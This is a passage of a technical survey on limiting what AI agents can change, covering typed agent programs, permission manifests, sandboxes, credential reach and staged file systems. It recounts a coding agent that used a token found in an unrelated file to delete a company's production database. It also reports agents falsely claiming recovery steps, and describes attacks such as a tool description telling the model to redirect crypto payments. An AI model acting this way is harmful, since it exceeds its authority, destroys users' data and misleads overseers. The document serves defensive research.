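In ETAS, the developer writes the program and the model chooses among the tools that the program offers. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the model writes programs too. ELBA uses Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows whether it can have side effects. The developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt, a list of available functions and the required type of the result. The model then writes a Haskell expression, which runs only if the compiler confirms that it has that type. If the check fails, ELBA returns the error to the model for another attempt.

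The expected type limits what a program can do. Suppose a developer offers a public calculator whose result must have type `Int`, a whole number. A malicious user asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial. In Haskell, any program that runs a delete command has a type marked `IO`, for input and output. That type doesn't match `Int`, so the compiler rejects the program before it can delete anything.

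Most agents need some effects, so the developer can define a type that allows fewer effects than `IO`. Zhou and colleagues built a bibliography assistant whose programs have the type `BibIO`. These programs can only search DBLP (a database of computer science publications), fetch an entry from it, and append a fetched entry to a file. Fetched entries have the type `Trusted`. The model's own code cannot create values of this type, so the model can't append a reference it invented. Over 100 tasks, the assistant wrote 925 citations, none with a false author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with a web search tool made such errors in 19 of its 1,002 citations.

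A generated program can call `agent` again to start a sub-agent. If the call occurs inside a `BibIO` program, the sub-agent's program must also fit `BibIO`. The parent can impose a stricter type, such as one that allows no effects, but not a looser one.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs with agent calls. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how capable or aligned the model is. However, generated code has to stay within a restricted version of Haskell that excludes loopholes such as `unsafePerformIO`, a function that can hide side effects from the type.

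The models had little trouble writing code that passed the type checker. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face malicious instructions, they averaged 0.13 retries per run. Only 7 of 2,688 runs exceeded the retry limit, and retries took 3.4% of the running time.

Strict policies reduce task completion much more. On the benchmark's 21 workplace-messaging tasks, four models each completed 14 to 18 without a policy and 8 to 10 with one. In a simulated worst case, where sub-agents carried out an attacker's instructions, the policies blocked all the attacks, while up to 42% succeeded without them. These policies restrict where information can flow, partly through checks at run time. The drop in completed tasks therefore reflects the strictness of those rules, not the effect of recording what a program may modify.

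### Bringing existing tools into the language

Even a fully typed agent eventually calls software written in another language. Someone has to wrap that software in a signature, which the compiler has to trust. Suppose the release team wraps its existing `publish_notes` and declares that it writes notes, but forgets to declare that it also sends mail. Every row built on that signature will omit the mail. The proofs will no longer apply because the host does something the signature doesn't declare, so a false signature is as harmful here as a false MCP hint.

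The team may need to trust only a few signatures, however. If it rewrote `publish_notes` in ETAS using one operation for writing files and another for sending messages, it would only have to trust the signatures of those two. The compiler would find the hidden message to the release team without anyone declaring it for the whole tool. Adam and colleagues get a similar benefit by annotating a limited set of library functions. Neither approach helps much with `run_command`. Its row could accurately include an operation such as `Shell.run`, but that would not show what the command might change.

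Rewriting tools takes work, and many existing agents aren't single programs that a compiler could read. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It presents a small formal language of the same name for describing agents from several popular frameworks, and uses it to check 835 agent configuration files from GitHub. Of these files, 94.1% lacked something that the language requires, such as a prompt, a model or a tool for ending the task. Many of them were incomplete by design. When Liu inspected 50 of the reported errors by hand, 23 were false alarms because Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing part. A compiler that read only the configuration would miss part of what such an agent does.

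λ_A also shows that giving agents types isn't enough to track what they change. Liu proves, with proofs that the proof assistant Coq checked, that well-typed agents fail only in defined ways and that loops with a step limit stop if each model and tool call finishes. But a tool's type records only its input and output. A tool that reads a ticket and a tool that deletes one could both have the type `Str → Str`, meaning that they take and return text. Liu leaves a full effect system to future work. The sketch of one in the paper gives all tools the same effect, `io`, so it would still not distinguish reading from deleting.

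Effect systems have also seen little adoption. Rytz notes in a dissertation that, after more than 25 years, Java's checked exceptions were the only such system in a widely used language. Models could make effect systems easier to adopt by writing the annotations and fixing type errors, and ELBA's low number of retries is encouraging. But the programs in those tests were written against a prepared library, so the results give little indication of how much effort it would take to convert a company's existing tools.

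### Kinds of change and particular resources

An effect row lists operations without their arguments. `update_ticket(42, text)` and `update_ticket(43, text)` might both have the row `Ticket.update`, whereas a footprint would show that they change different tickets. Similarly, `Repo.apply` shows that a program may patch a repository, but not which files the patch touches.

Each of Lucassen's effects combines a kind of action, such as reading or writing, with a *region*, which stands for a set of memory locations. Lucassen considered using variable names instead, but one variable can refer to different locations at different times, and two variables can refer to the same location. Regions can separate tickets from release notes, but they can't identify a ticket whose number the model will choose later, because effects can't depend on run-time values.

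ETAS can make some distinctions of this kind because its operations can take types as parameters. A team that knows in advance that it has public and internal notes could give each kind its own version of a write operation. When the model supplies a ticket number or file path, the program has to rely on the host to check the actual arguments.

Zhou and colleagues handle files with a type called `RIO`. Programs of this type need a `Path` value to open a file and can't use a path written as ordinary text. The developer first supplies a `Path` for a whole folder, which the program can narrow to a subfolder or a single file, but it can't create a `Path` from scratch. Each time the program narrows a `Path`, ELBA follows any symbolic links and rejects a result outside the original folder. If the release assistant received a `Path` only for the notes folder, its file changes would stay within `file:notes/*`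 whatever version number the model supplied. This limit comes from the `Path` the developer supplies, not from the type `RIO`, which doesn't contain the folder's name, and ELBA enforces it as the program runs.

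## Taking permissions as the bound

ELBA's `Path` values limit which files a program can write, whatever code the model produces. Operating systems and online services have long set similar limits for software in any language. If a tool's account can write only to the notes folder, the tool can't change files elsewhere, even if its description is false or an attacker controls what the model does. A harness can therefore treat everything a call has permission to change as its may-modify set, without considering the call's purpose or the code behind it.

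This approach is most useful for `run_command`. Declarations and code analysis could not bound `make docs` more tightly than the permissions of the account that runs it. But the release team can tighten those permissions by running the command under an account that can write only to the `docs` folder and has no network access. The team then gets a narrow bound without having to read the build file.

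### What the bound has to cover

The operating-system account determines which local files a tool can write. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine which requests remote services will accept from it. A sandbox can remove some of this access.

The bound holds only if it covers every route by which the tool can change external state. Blocking `make docs` from the network, for example, achieves little if the command can have another program on the same machine send a message for it. If the command can edit a script that an administrator's account runs every night, it can change anything the administrator can.

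Precision depends on how narrow the permissions are, and by default they are often broad. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that many MCP servers run as local processes that inherit the agent's operating-system privileges. In that setup, `read_ticket` gets the same bound as `run_command`. If the team ran `read_ticket` in its own sandbox, with a token that can only read tickets, its bound would be empty.

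A 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, carried out in May and June 2026, suggests that few companies are this careful. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), agents at about four in ten organisations reached data they weren't approved to access, and 40% of developers gave agents access that persisted after the task. 1Password sells software for managing credentials, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. The figures also cover access to data in general, so they don't show how much of it the agents could modify.

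### AgentBound's manifests

Android apps list the permissions they need in a manifest, and the phone enforces the list. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to do the same for MCP servers. Its manifests use a fixed vocabulary of 18 capabilities:

| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read; write or create; delete |
| System | Read environment variables; set them; run operating-system commands; inspect or stop other processes |
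| Network | Make outgoing connections; accept incoming ones; use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Use the camera, microphone or speaker; capture the screen |
| Other | Find the location; post notifications; read the clipboard; write to it |

To choose the permissions, the researchers collected 16 uses of agents from the literature and matched each with the Android permissions it would need. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, such as access to body sensors, and merged others that overlapped. They then added permissions that desktop programs need, such as access to environment variables, which may hold secret keys.

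A manifest names capabilities but no particular resources. The one for `publish_notes` would include `mcp.ac.filesystem.write` and `mcp.ac.network.client`, but not the notes folder or the mail service. When the server starts, the agent turns each capability into a specific permission, such as write access to one folder, and asks the user to consent. But a developer can put permissions that never change in the manifest, such as the address of the only service a tool contacts. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run.

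With suitable permissions, the bound for `publish_notes` would be `file:notes/*`, the log folder, and anything the issue tracker and the mail service accept from the tool's credentials. This bound is looser than the set from the MOD analysis, which identified the two message channels, but it would still hold if the supplier replaced the tool's code.

### Generating manifests from source code

Few developers will write manifests for a system that nobody uses yet, so Bühler and colleagues generate them with language models. GPT-5-mini reads a server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests. GPT-5 then merges them into one, and a conventional program rejects any capability outside the vocabulary.

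The models may miss some capabilities. A missing entry makes a footprint unsound, but AgentBound enforces its manifests, so a tool fails if it tries to use a capability that its manifest omits. An unnecessary capability in the manifest only loosens the bound.

The researchers generated manifests for 296 of the 300 most popular servers in the PulseMCP directory, ranked by GitHub stars. The other four would not download intact. These were the most common capabilities:

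| Capability | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Make outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |

About half of these servers apparently don't need to write files, but without a sandbox many of them could write anywhere in the user's folders. Network access is harder to withhold because so many servers need it. For those servers, the bound on remote changes depends on which services they can contact and what their credentials allow there.

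Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the generated manifests are accurate. They posted manifests for 96 of the servers on GitHub and asked the developers whether each was correct and complete. About 25 replied, accepting 17 manifests and rejecting four, with another four still under discussion. The 80.9% matches 17 of the 21 settled cases. Even if those 21 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%, and developers who answer such requests may not be typical.

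The developers reviewed only the general capabilities, not the specific folders and addresses that would determine the bound in practice. One developer objected that a server should be able to read only the environment variables it uses. AgentBound narrows this permission, but only when the server starts. Another noted that a server didn't need to read files because it only contacted web services.

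The researchers put the generator's recall at 100% because no developer reported a missing capability, but their own manual check makes that doubtful. Two of them wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the same servers. These agreed with the generated manifests on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.4%), but whole manifests matched for only 28 of the 48 servers, and 23 of the 29 differences were capabilities that the generator had left out. Some developers probably confirmed a list without checking it against the code. A user would discover many of these omissions only when a tool stopped working.

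### Enforcing the permissions

AgentBound's enforcement layer, AgentBox, runs each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and the network. The server starts with no access. AgentBox then makes the permitted folders visible, as read-only or writable, and supplies the permitted environment variables. It looks up the IP address of each permitted host and sets a firewall to block outgoing traffic to any other address. Unlike Adam and colleagues' per-call sandboxes, AgentBox requires no changes to the server's code.

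The network limit has gaps. The firewall filters by IP address, so it can't distinguish between two websites that share one. AgentBox also installs the server's package before it turns the firewall on, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access. For cameras and microphones, AgentBox can only grant full access or none. It also relies on Docker (the container software) and the Linux kernel to keep the server contained.

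AgentBox adds little delay. On a Mac and a Linux machine, it added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to the startup time of each of five servers. After that, operations such as reading a file or fetching a web page were delayed by an average of 0.6 milliseconds on the Mac and 0.29 on Linux, far less than the time a language model takes to produce a single reply.

The researchers also ran malicious servers in AgentBox. One was a Google Maps server written to secretly send its requests to an attacker's machine. It stored the attacker's address as number codes and assembled the address only while running, so a text search of the code would have missed it. The firewall allowed connections only to Google's host, so it blocked the requests without anyone having to understand the code.

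AgentBox stopped all nine attacks that needed resources outside the granted permissions, which is roughly what any working sandbox should do. The attacks that got through stayed within those permissions, which shows the method's limit. In one case, the description of a tool for telling the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments to another account. The payment tool was allowed to make payments, so AgentBox did not block them. In another case, an attacker could insert database commands into a request to a server that legitimately used the database.

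Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent this kind of misuse. Permissions are still a sound bound on these payments, since a correct may-modify set for the payment tool would include every account it can pay. But the set doesn't distinguish the intended payment from the attacker's. Similarly, a release assistant with permission to write `file:notes/*` can replace years of notes with blank pages.

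AgentBox also confines only MCP servers. A shell that comes with the harness runs outside its containers and needs a sandbox of its own.

### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud platform. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage.

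To do this, the agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task, according to Financial Express. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it gave access to Railway's whole infrastructure API, which programs use to manage everything hosted there. A single request deleted the volume, which held the production data and its backups.

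Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the broadest scope available and acknowledges that the company's token-creation page didn't make the choice of scope obvious. The API carried out the deletion immediately, although the same action on Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added that delay to the API.

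Accounts of the recovery differ. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* describes a partial restoration with large gaps, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. These reports match the situation in Crane's first post, which he wrote while Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. In Leib's later report for ABC News, the best independent source, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirm that Railway restored the data. The claim that PocketOS got *all* of it back comes from Railway. It's also unclear which copy Railway restored from. Railway had stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable and that the company also keeps separate disaster backups off-site.

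The token's permissions gave a sound bound in this case, but Crane judged the token by the purpose he had created it for, and it allowed far more than that. Anyone who estimates a may-modify set from a credential's intended purpose can make the same mistake.

Railway's *Public API* now lists three types of token. An account token can do anything its owner can do, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment of one project. A project token for staging should therefore have kept production out of reach. The types differ only in which resources they reach, not in which actions they allow, so a user who wanted a token only for managing domains could not have chosen one from this list. Railway's newer sign-in method for other companies' apps does offer levels of access, including view-only, according to its guidance for agents.

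### Following credentials to their full reach

PocketOS had not given the agent the token for its task, but the agent could read the file that contained it, and that was enough to let it delete the volume. Permission to read can therefore enlarge the set of things a call may change, so a bound based only on the credentials the harness gives a tool is unsound.

A team can calculate the full reach by treating every account, key and token as a credential. Let *K*₀ contain the credentials a tool starts with, and let *W*(*k*) be the resources that credential *k* can change. Let *next*(*k*) contain the further credentials that *k* leads to, either because it can read them or because it can alter a program that runs with them. The full set *K* is the smallest one that contains *K*₀ and also contains *next*(*k*) for every *k* in *K*. Then

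*M*(*t*, *a*, *s*) ⊆ ⋃ *W*(*k*), taken over every *k* in *K*

The calculation is a fixed-point iteration like the one for MOD sets. For `run_command` on the release team's build machine, it might go as follows:

| Credential | What it can change | Credentials it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Build account | `file:build/*` | Web host's key, in a settings file |
| Web host's key | The whole public site | Mail service's key, stored on the host |
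| Mail service's key | `message:*` | None |

The command can change the build folder, rewrite the public site, and send mail to every list. Someone who checked only the build account's file permissions would find only the first of these. Moving the web host's key to another machine that the build account can't reach would prevent the other two.

Filling in the table is the hard part in practice, because secrets turn up in old scripts, shell histories and configuration files. Help Net Security reports that about a quarter of developers in the 1Password survey write credentials directly into such files. A sandbox that exposes only the files a task needs makes the search much shorter.

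### When the permissions themselves can change

The calculation assumes that nobody changes the permissions while the agent works. Many systems let users share files, create accounts or issue new tokens, and an agent with the right access could do these things too. This raises the question of whether an agent that can't write to a resource now could ever gain permission to.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system. They represent permissions as an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each *subject* (such as a user or a running program) and a column for each *object* (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A system also has a fixed list of commands that can change the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user the right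 to read it:

```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of basic operations with no loops. These operations can add or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands can enter it into a cell that didn't already contain it, and a starting table is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

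The proof shows that such a system can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and ownership links each subject to the next. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's state. Each move becomes a command that replaces these rights, and when the machine reaches the end of the tape used so far, the command also creates another subject. One right represents the machine's final state, and it leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for all machines whether that happens.

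Harrison and colleagues asked whether a right could leak anywhere in the table. A release team would more likely want to know whether one agent can gain one right over one resource. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* shows that this narrower question is undecidable too.

As with Rice's theorem, someone may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Several restrictions also make the question decidable for a whole class of systems:

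| Restriction | Is the question decidable? |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one basic operation | Yes |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but it can take impractically long |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each checks at most one right | Yes |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each checks at most two rights | No |
| Rights spread only by the rules of the take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

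Harrison and colleagues proved the first two results, though Tripunitara and Li later repaired part of the first proof, which had wrongly assumed that commands that delete rights make no difference. The first restriction is unrealistic, because under it a user could not create a file and become its owner in a single command. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* lists the next two results, which show how little it takes to lose decidability. Jones, Lipton and Snyder published the last result in 1976, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*.

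The take-grant model fits the PocketOS case most closely. Under its "take" rule, a subject with the take right over another can acquire any right that the other holds. An agent that can read a token has, in effect, the take right over the token's account. The agent at PocketOS could take the account's right to delete the volume. A program can easily follow such links from one credential to the next.

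A team can avoid the problem by fixing an agent's permissions for the length of a run. AgentBox comes close, because it sets a server's folders and firewall when the container starts. If an agent must be able to issue tokens or create accounts, the team can over-approximate by counting every right the agent could grant as one it already holds. For an agent with an administrator's credentials, that bound would include everything the service lets an administrator change.

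## Observing changes before they become permanent

Running `make docs` from an account that can write only to the `docs` folder confines its changes to that folder, but the permissions don't show whether it will update one page or delete them all. If the system can hold changes back, nobody has to predict this, because the harness can run the command, record exactly what it changed, and let someone decide whether to keep the changes. Zhong and colleagues argue that file systems should work this way for agents. Neither people nor filters can reliably tell what a command will do from its text, but the file system handles every read and write and can report them.

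Observing changes before they become permanent is an older idea than AI agents. Mbox, a sandbox from MIT CSAIL, ran ordinary programs on a layered file system and let users choose afterwards which changes to commit.

### How an overlay file system works

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes `try`, a Linux utility that holds back a command's file changes. The user types `try` in front of the command, which then runs on an *overlay file system*, a merged view of two layers. The lower layer is the real file system, which the command can read but not alter. The upper layer starts as an empty folder and collects the changes. When the command opens a file, the overlay checks the upper layer first, then the lower one if the file isn't there.

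Suppose the release team runs `try make docs`, and the build does four things:

| Step in the build | What the upper layer gains | What the build then sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `template.html` | Nothing | The original file |
| Rewrites `index.html` | The new version | The new version |
| Deletes `old.html` | A *whiteout*, a marker that hides the original | No such file |
| Creates `api.html` | The new file | The new file |

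When the build ends, the real folder is unchanged, and the upper layer records one modified file, one deleted file and one added file. `try` lists these changes and prompts the user to confirm them. If the user agrees, `try` moves each modified or added file to its real location and deletes each original that has a whiteout. Otherwise it discards the layer. The user can also apply only some of the changes, or keep the layer and run the next command on top of it.

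In one of the researchers' examples, a language model writes a script to clean up the folder that contains it. The script first tries to identify that folder. When it is called from certain places, this step fails, and the script then deletes every file the user can write to. When the script runs under `try`, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` listed as deleted while both are still intact.

Running the real command also avoids relying on a preview built by the command's developer. In a comparison of `try` with the built-in dry runs of five programs, the file-copying program `rsync` left some effects out of its log, while `try` reported them all. Using `try` adds some running time. Even a trivial command took 165 milliseconds, mostly for setup, and five scripts written by a language model took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long as usual.

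A single list of changes for a whole script can make it hard to find the line that went wrong. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) stacks two overlays to list each command's changes separately. In one example, a script is meant to sort photos into a folder for each year. The folders don't exist yet, so the script renames a photo to "2022", and the next photo from that year overwrites it. The list beside the command responsible shows the mistake, and the original photos are unharmed.

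These lists are complete only if every write goes through the overlay. `try` ensures this with *namespaces*, a Linux feature that gives a program its own view of the system. The merged view replaces the entire file system for that program. ShellVis runs on macOS, which lacks namespaces. If a script run under ShellVis writes to a file using its full path, it changes the original, and the list omits the change.

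### Keeping the old versions instead

An ordinary overlay makes the user decide early whether to keep a command's changes, because other programs can't use them until the user commits them, and the user can't undo them after that. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative in *NaSh*, their design for a shell that takes instructions in plain language. NaSh would let a command change the real files but save the old versions in a separate layer, which they call an *inverse overlay*. Committing would discard the old versions, and undoing would restore them. A user could keep the layers for weeks, limited only by disk space, and undo one command without undoing later ones.

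NaSh would use these layers to produce an *effect summary*, a compact list of every file or folder that a command added, deleted or modified. This is useful when an instruction is ambiguous. If someone asks the model to delete all log files in a folder, it isn't clear whether that includes hidden files or those in subfolders. They can see from the summary which interpretation the model chose.

Undoing a command late can break changes made after it. If one command installs a package and a later one installs another package that depends on it, undoing only the first command breaks the second package. Gyawali and colleagues propose detecting cases where both commands changed the same file, but a dependency like this one is much harder to find. They also don't evaluate the design.

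An inverse overlay lets changes reach external state, where other programs can see them immediately. If the release assistant put a bad page on the public site, visitors could read it before anyone restored the old one. The ordinary overlay is safer for a site that visitors read directly.

### What goes wrong without staging

Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports of agents misusing files date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers analysed the impact of the 207 incidents and attacks, and calculated each percentage only from reports that included the relevant detail.

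In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as login keys. Version control tools like Git wouldn't have recorded this damage because they track only selected files inside a project. In 40% of cases, at least some of the data was lost for good.

In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Another 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% made false claims, such as inventing recovery steps. An agent that doesn't know it has deleted a file can't restore it or warn the user, so there is a case for showing the agent a list of its changes as well.

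The figures cover only harm that someone noticed and chose to publish, so they can't be used to measure how often agents cause harm. They may also overstate how far the harm spreads, since people are more likely to complain publicly about a wiped drive than a damaged source file.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits on top of the entire existing one. An agent's commands run inside YoloFS, which stages every change until the user commits or discards it. The agent can't commit its own changes.

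YoloFS also lets the agent undo a single command. An ordinary overlay can't do this easily, because its upper layer mixes the changes from every command. A separate layer for each command would keep the changes apart, but each added layer slows file lookups, and Linux's overlay system failed at about 50 layers in the researchers' tests. YoloFS instead keeps one map from file names to their current contents and records the history in a separate journal. Reading a file requires only the map, so a long history doesn't slow reads.

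After each command, YoloFS marks a *snapshot* in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, modified or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can *travel* back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still review them, and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

Staging can't protect a secret that the agent has already read, so YoloFS controls access to each path with rules. A rule can allow access, deny it, allow only reading, or require the user's approval, either for every access or only for writing. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a program tries to open a file that needs approval, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user, and it denies access if the user doesn't answer in time.

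In the `cargo build` attack, the build could start without a prompt. The user would see a prompt only when the malicious build script tried to read the login key. The altered shell configuration would stay in the staging area, where the agent could undo it.

### Eight corrections and three failures

To test whether agents use this information, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command also does hidden damage. They used projects of only 10 to 41 lines so that an agent could easily inspect the code first. In some tasks a readable script caused the damage, and in others a compiled program or a script several steps removed from the command did.

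Without YoloFS, Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before going on. OpenAI's Codex asked for approval in all 11, but only because its sandbox had blocked the commands, and it didn't mention the hidden effects when it asked.

With YoloFS, no damage reached the real files in any task. In eight tasks, Claude noticed the problem in the list of changes and went back to the earlier snapshot without being told to look for damage. For example, a compiled code-style checker deleted two source files, which Claude judged unusual for such a tool.

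Claude accepted the damage in the other three tasks:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment.
- An installation script replaced the project's configuration and its `.env` file with production defaults. Claude concluded that the new contents were safe and expected.
- A program for repairing configuration files reset two of them. Claude read both and took the changes for legitimate fixes.

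In each of these failures, Claude had an accurate list of changes, but the changes looked like something the task might require. To reject them, it would have needed to know what the user wanted to keep, which a list of modified files doesn't show. Hidden code doesn't explain the failures, since Claude missed the damage from a readable deployment script in a ten-line project but caught the damage from two of the three compiled programs.

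Zhong and colleagues class these three tasks as correctable by the user because the changes were still waiting for review. The mechanism does let a user correct them, but an automated driver took the user's place in the tests, so the tests don't show that a person would have spotted the reset configuration.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, so staging didn't interfere with simple work. With YoloFS, users had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. This count covers only interruptions that the agent needed resolved before it could continue, so it leaves out the final review, where YoloFS moves much of the user's work.

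### Staging a whole task

A set of changes can be harmful even if each call looks reasonable. In an example from *Cordon*, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon therefore checks the task as a whole, which it treats as a *semantic transaction*. It intercepts each tool call and keeps three things until the check:

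- Changes to local files go into a *shadow state*, which works much like an overlay.
- Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an *effect outbox*.
- A graph records which results the agent used to produce each later result, file change or message.

The rule for committing a transaction *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*E* contains the outgoing actions, *W* the local writes and *D* the local deletions. *C*ₜ combines the user's current intent, the authority the agent has received and the system's policy. A task can commit only if it satisfies all three, its outgoing actions are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse its local changes. To be valid, a task must have no path in the graph from a secret to an unauthorised recipient. Cordon can therefore block the chat message even if the summary has reworded the secret, provided the graph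 recorded the connection.

Suppose the release team splits `publish_notes` into one tool that writes the file and another that sends the announcement. Cordon would keep the new notes in shadow state and the announcement in the outbox. If the task failed its checks, the site would not change and no announcement would go to subscribers.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar unit that covers a whole task. The unit commits only if the task's conditions hold. Otherwise, it rolls back its effects or compensates for them.

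Cordon's developers tested it on 45 workflows designed to end in a forbidden effect. An unprotected agent produced the effect every time. Cordon prevented it in all 45 workflows, while simplified versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, prevented it in 14 and detected it too late in another five.

This comparison favours Cordon. The workflows test the kinds of risk that its rules describe, and the other defences were adapters written for the experiment rather than the products people use. The 14 successes are also a total across nine types of defence, each tested on only five workflows. The results support the narrower claim that some harm can be detected only by considering several calls together. In one workflow, a clean-up command deleted many files inside a folder where deletion was allowed. A sandbox would have allowed this, but Cordon counted the staged deletions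 and found that they exceeded its limit.

Cordon also restored files in 15 trials where an agent had made unwanted changes to a project. It undid the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its task each time. Git's ordinary restore command left behind files that Git wasn't tracking, and the agent couldn't continue in any trial. A more thorough clean-up with Git worked in 12 of the 15, but it didn't restore altered file permissions.

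When the user approved everything, approvals raised the average task time in the 45 workflows from 26 seconds to 31. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Cordon relies on a specification of each tool's reads, writes and effects to recognise which calls belong in the outbox. Like other declarations, a specification can be incomplete, so a tool could send undeclared mail before anyone has checked the task. Shell commands are less exposed because Cordon blocks their network access by default. Cordon either rejects tools it can't interpret or records that they have crossed the boundary. It can't recall an action after releasing it.

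### One run at a time

A staged run shows only the changes a command made in that run, and another run could make different ones. If `publish_notes` runs once without making an announcement, a harness should not stop prompting about it, because a later run could still make one.

When a user decides whether to accept a run, what the command might have done under other conditions is irrelevant, because the user is approving a particular set of file changes. The harness must commit those same changes and not run the command again. A dry run followed by a real run gives a weaker assurance because the second run might behave differently. For example, `make docs` might download a newer theme the second time.

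The real files can also change between the run and the commit. If a colleague edits `index.html` before the agent's version is committed, the commit could overwrite the edit. BranchFS, the file system in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), prevents such conflicts between agents working in parallel branches. When one branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others, so they can't commit changes based on outdated files.

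A scheduler can observe what commands do instead of predicting it. The experimental system hS needs no advance list of what each command in a script touches. It runs the commands out of order under `try`, which can trace the files they read and write. If a command has read something that a command earlier in the script should have changed first, hS discards the later command's effects. Lamprou and colleagues report that this made scripts run up to 9.3 times as fast.

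Some changes take effect only after they become permanent. A list of changes may show that a command added a line to the user's shell configuration, but the line does nothing until the user opens a new terminal, and by then it runs outside the staging area. The reviewer therefore has to predict what the code will do, which staging was meant to avoid.

### Effects that leave the machine

An overlay holds back only files. *Do, or do not. There is no try*, the utility's documentation, warns that `try` isn't a full sandbox and lets all network calls through. If the release team ran the original `publish_notes` under `try`, the notes would stay in the upper layer while the mail service sent the announcement. Subscribers would follow a link to a page that didn't exist yet, and might never exist if the team rejected the changes.

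`try` can cut off the network, but `publish_notes` needs it to read the tickets. NaSh would block outside calls unless the user permits them. To avoid prompting the user for each call, Gyawali and colleagues suggest skipping the call and any code that needs its result, running everything else, and asking only when nothing more can run.

An outbox can hold an action only if the agent can continue without the result. An announcement can wait, but if the release notes must include a payment's confirmation number, the agent can't finish them until the payment has gone through. Payments and sent messages often have no literal undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

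### Reading the list

Staging replaces many small decisions with one large one, which helps if the list of changes is short. The seven programmers who tried ShellVis all found it helpful, but they were working on small scripts. One of Zhong and colleagues' performance tests of YoloFS built and repeatedly modified the Linux kernel, and the final commit contained more than 100,000 files. YoloFS needed only 3.5 extra seconds to commit them, but no person could review that many.

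Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changes can overwhelm users. They provide an add-on that uses a language model to summarise the list, starting with the most important changes. This makes the list readable, but the summary may omit a reset configuration if the model classifies it as normal. Users of `try` seem to rely on simpler signs. They often reject a command's changes when it has written outside the expected folder or altered more files than they expected. Accepting only some of the changes is also risky, because a file may depend on a folder that the user has rejected.

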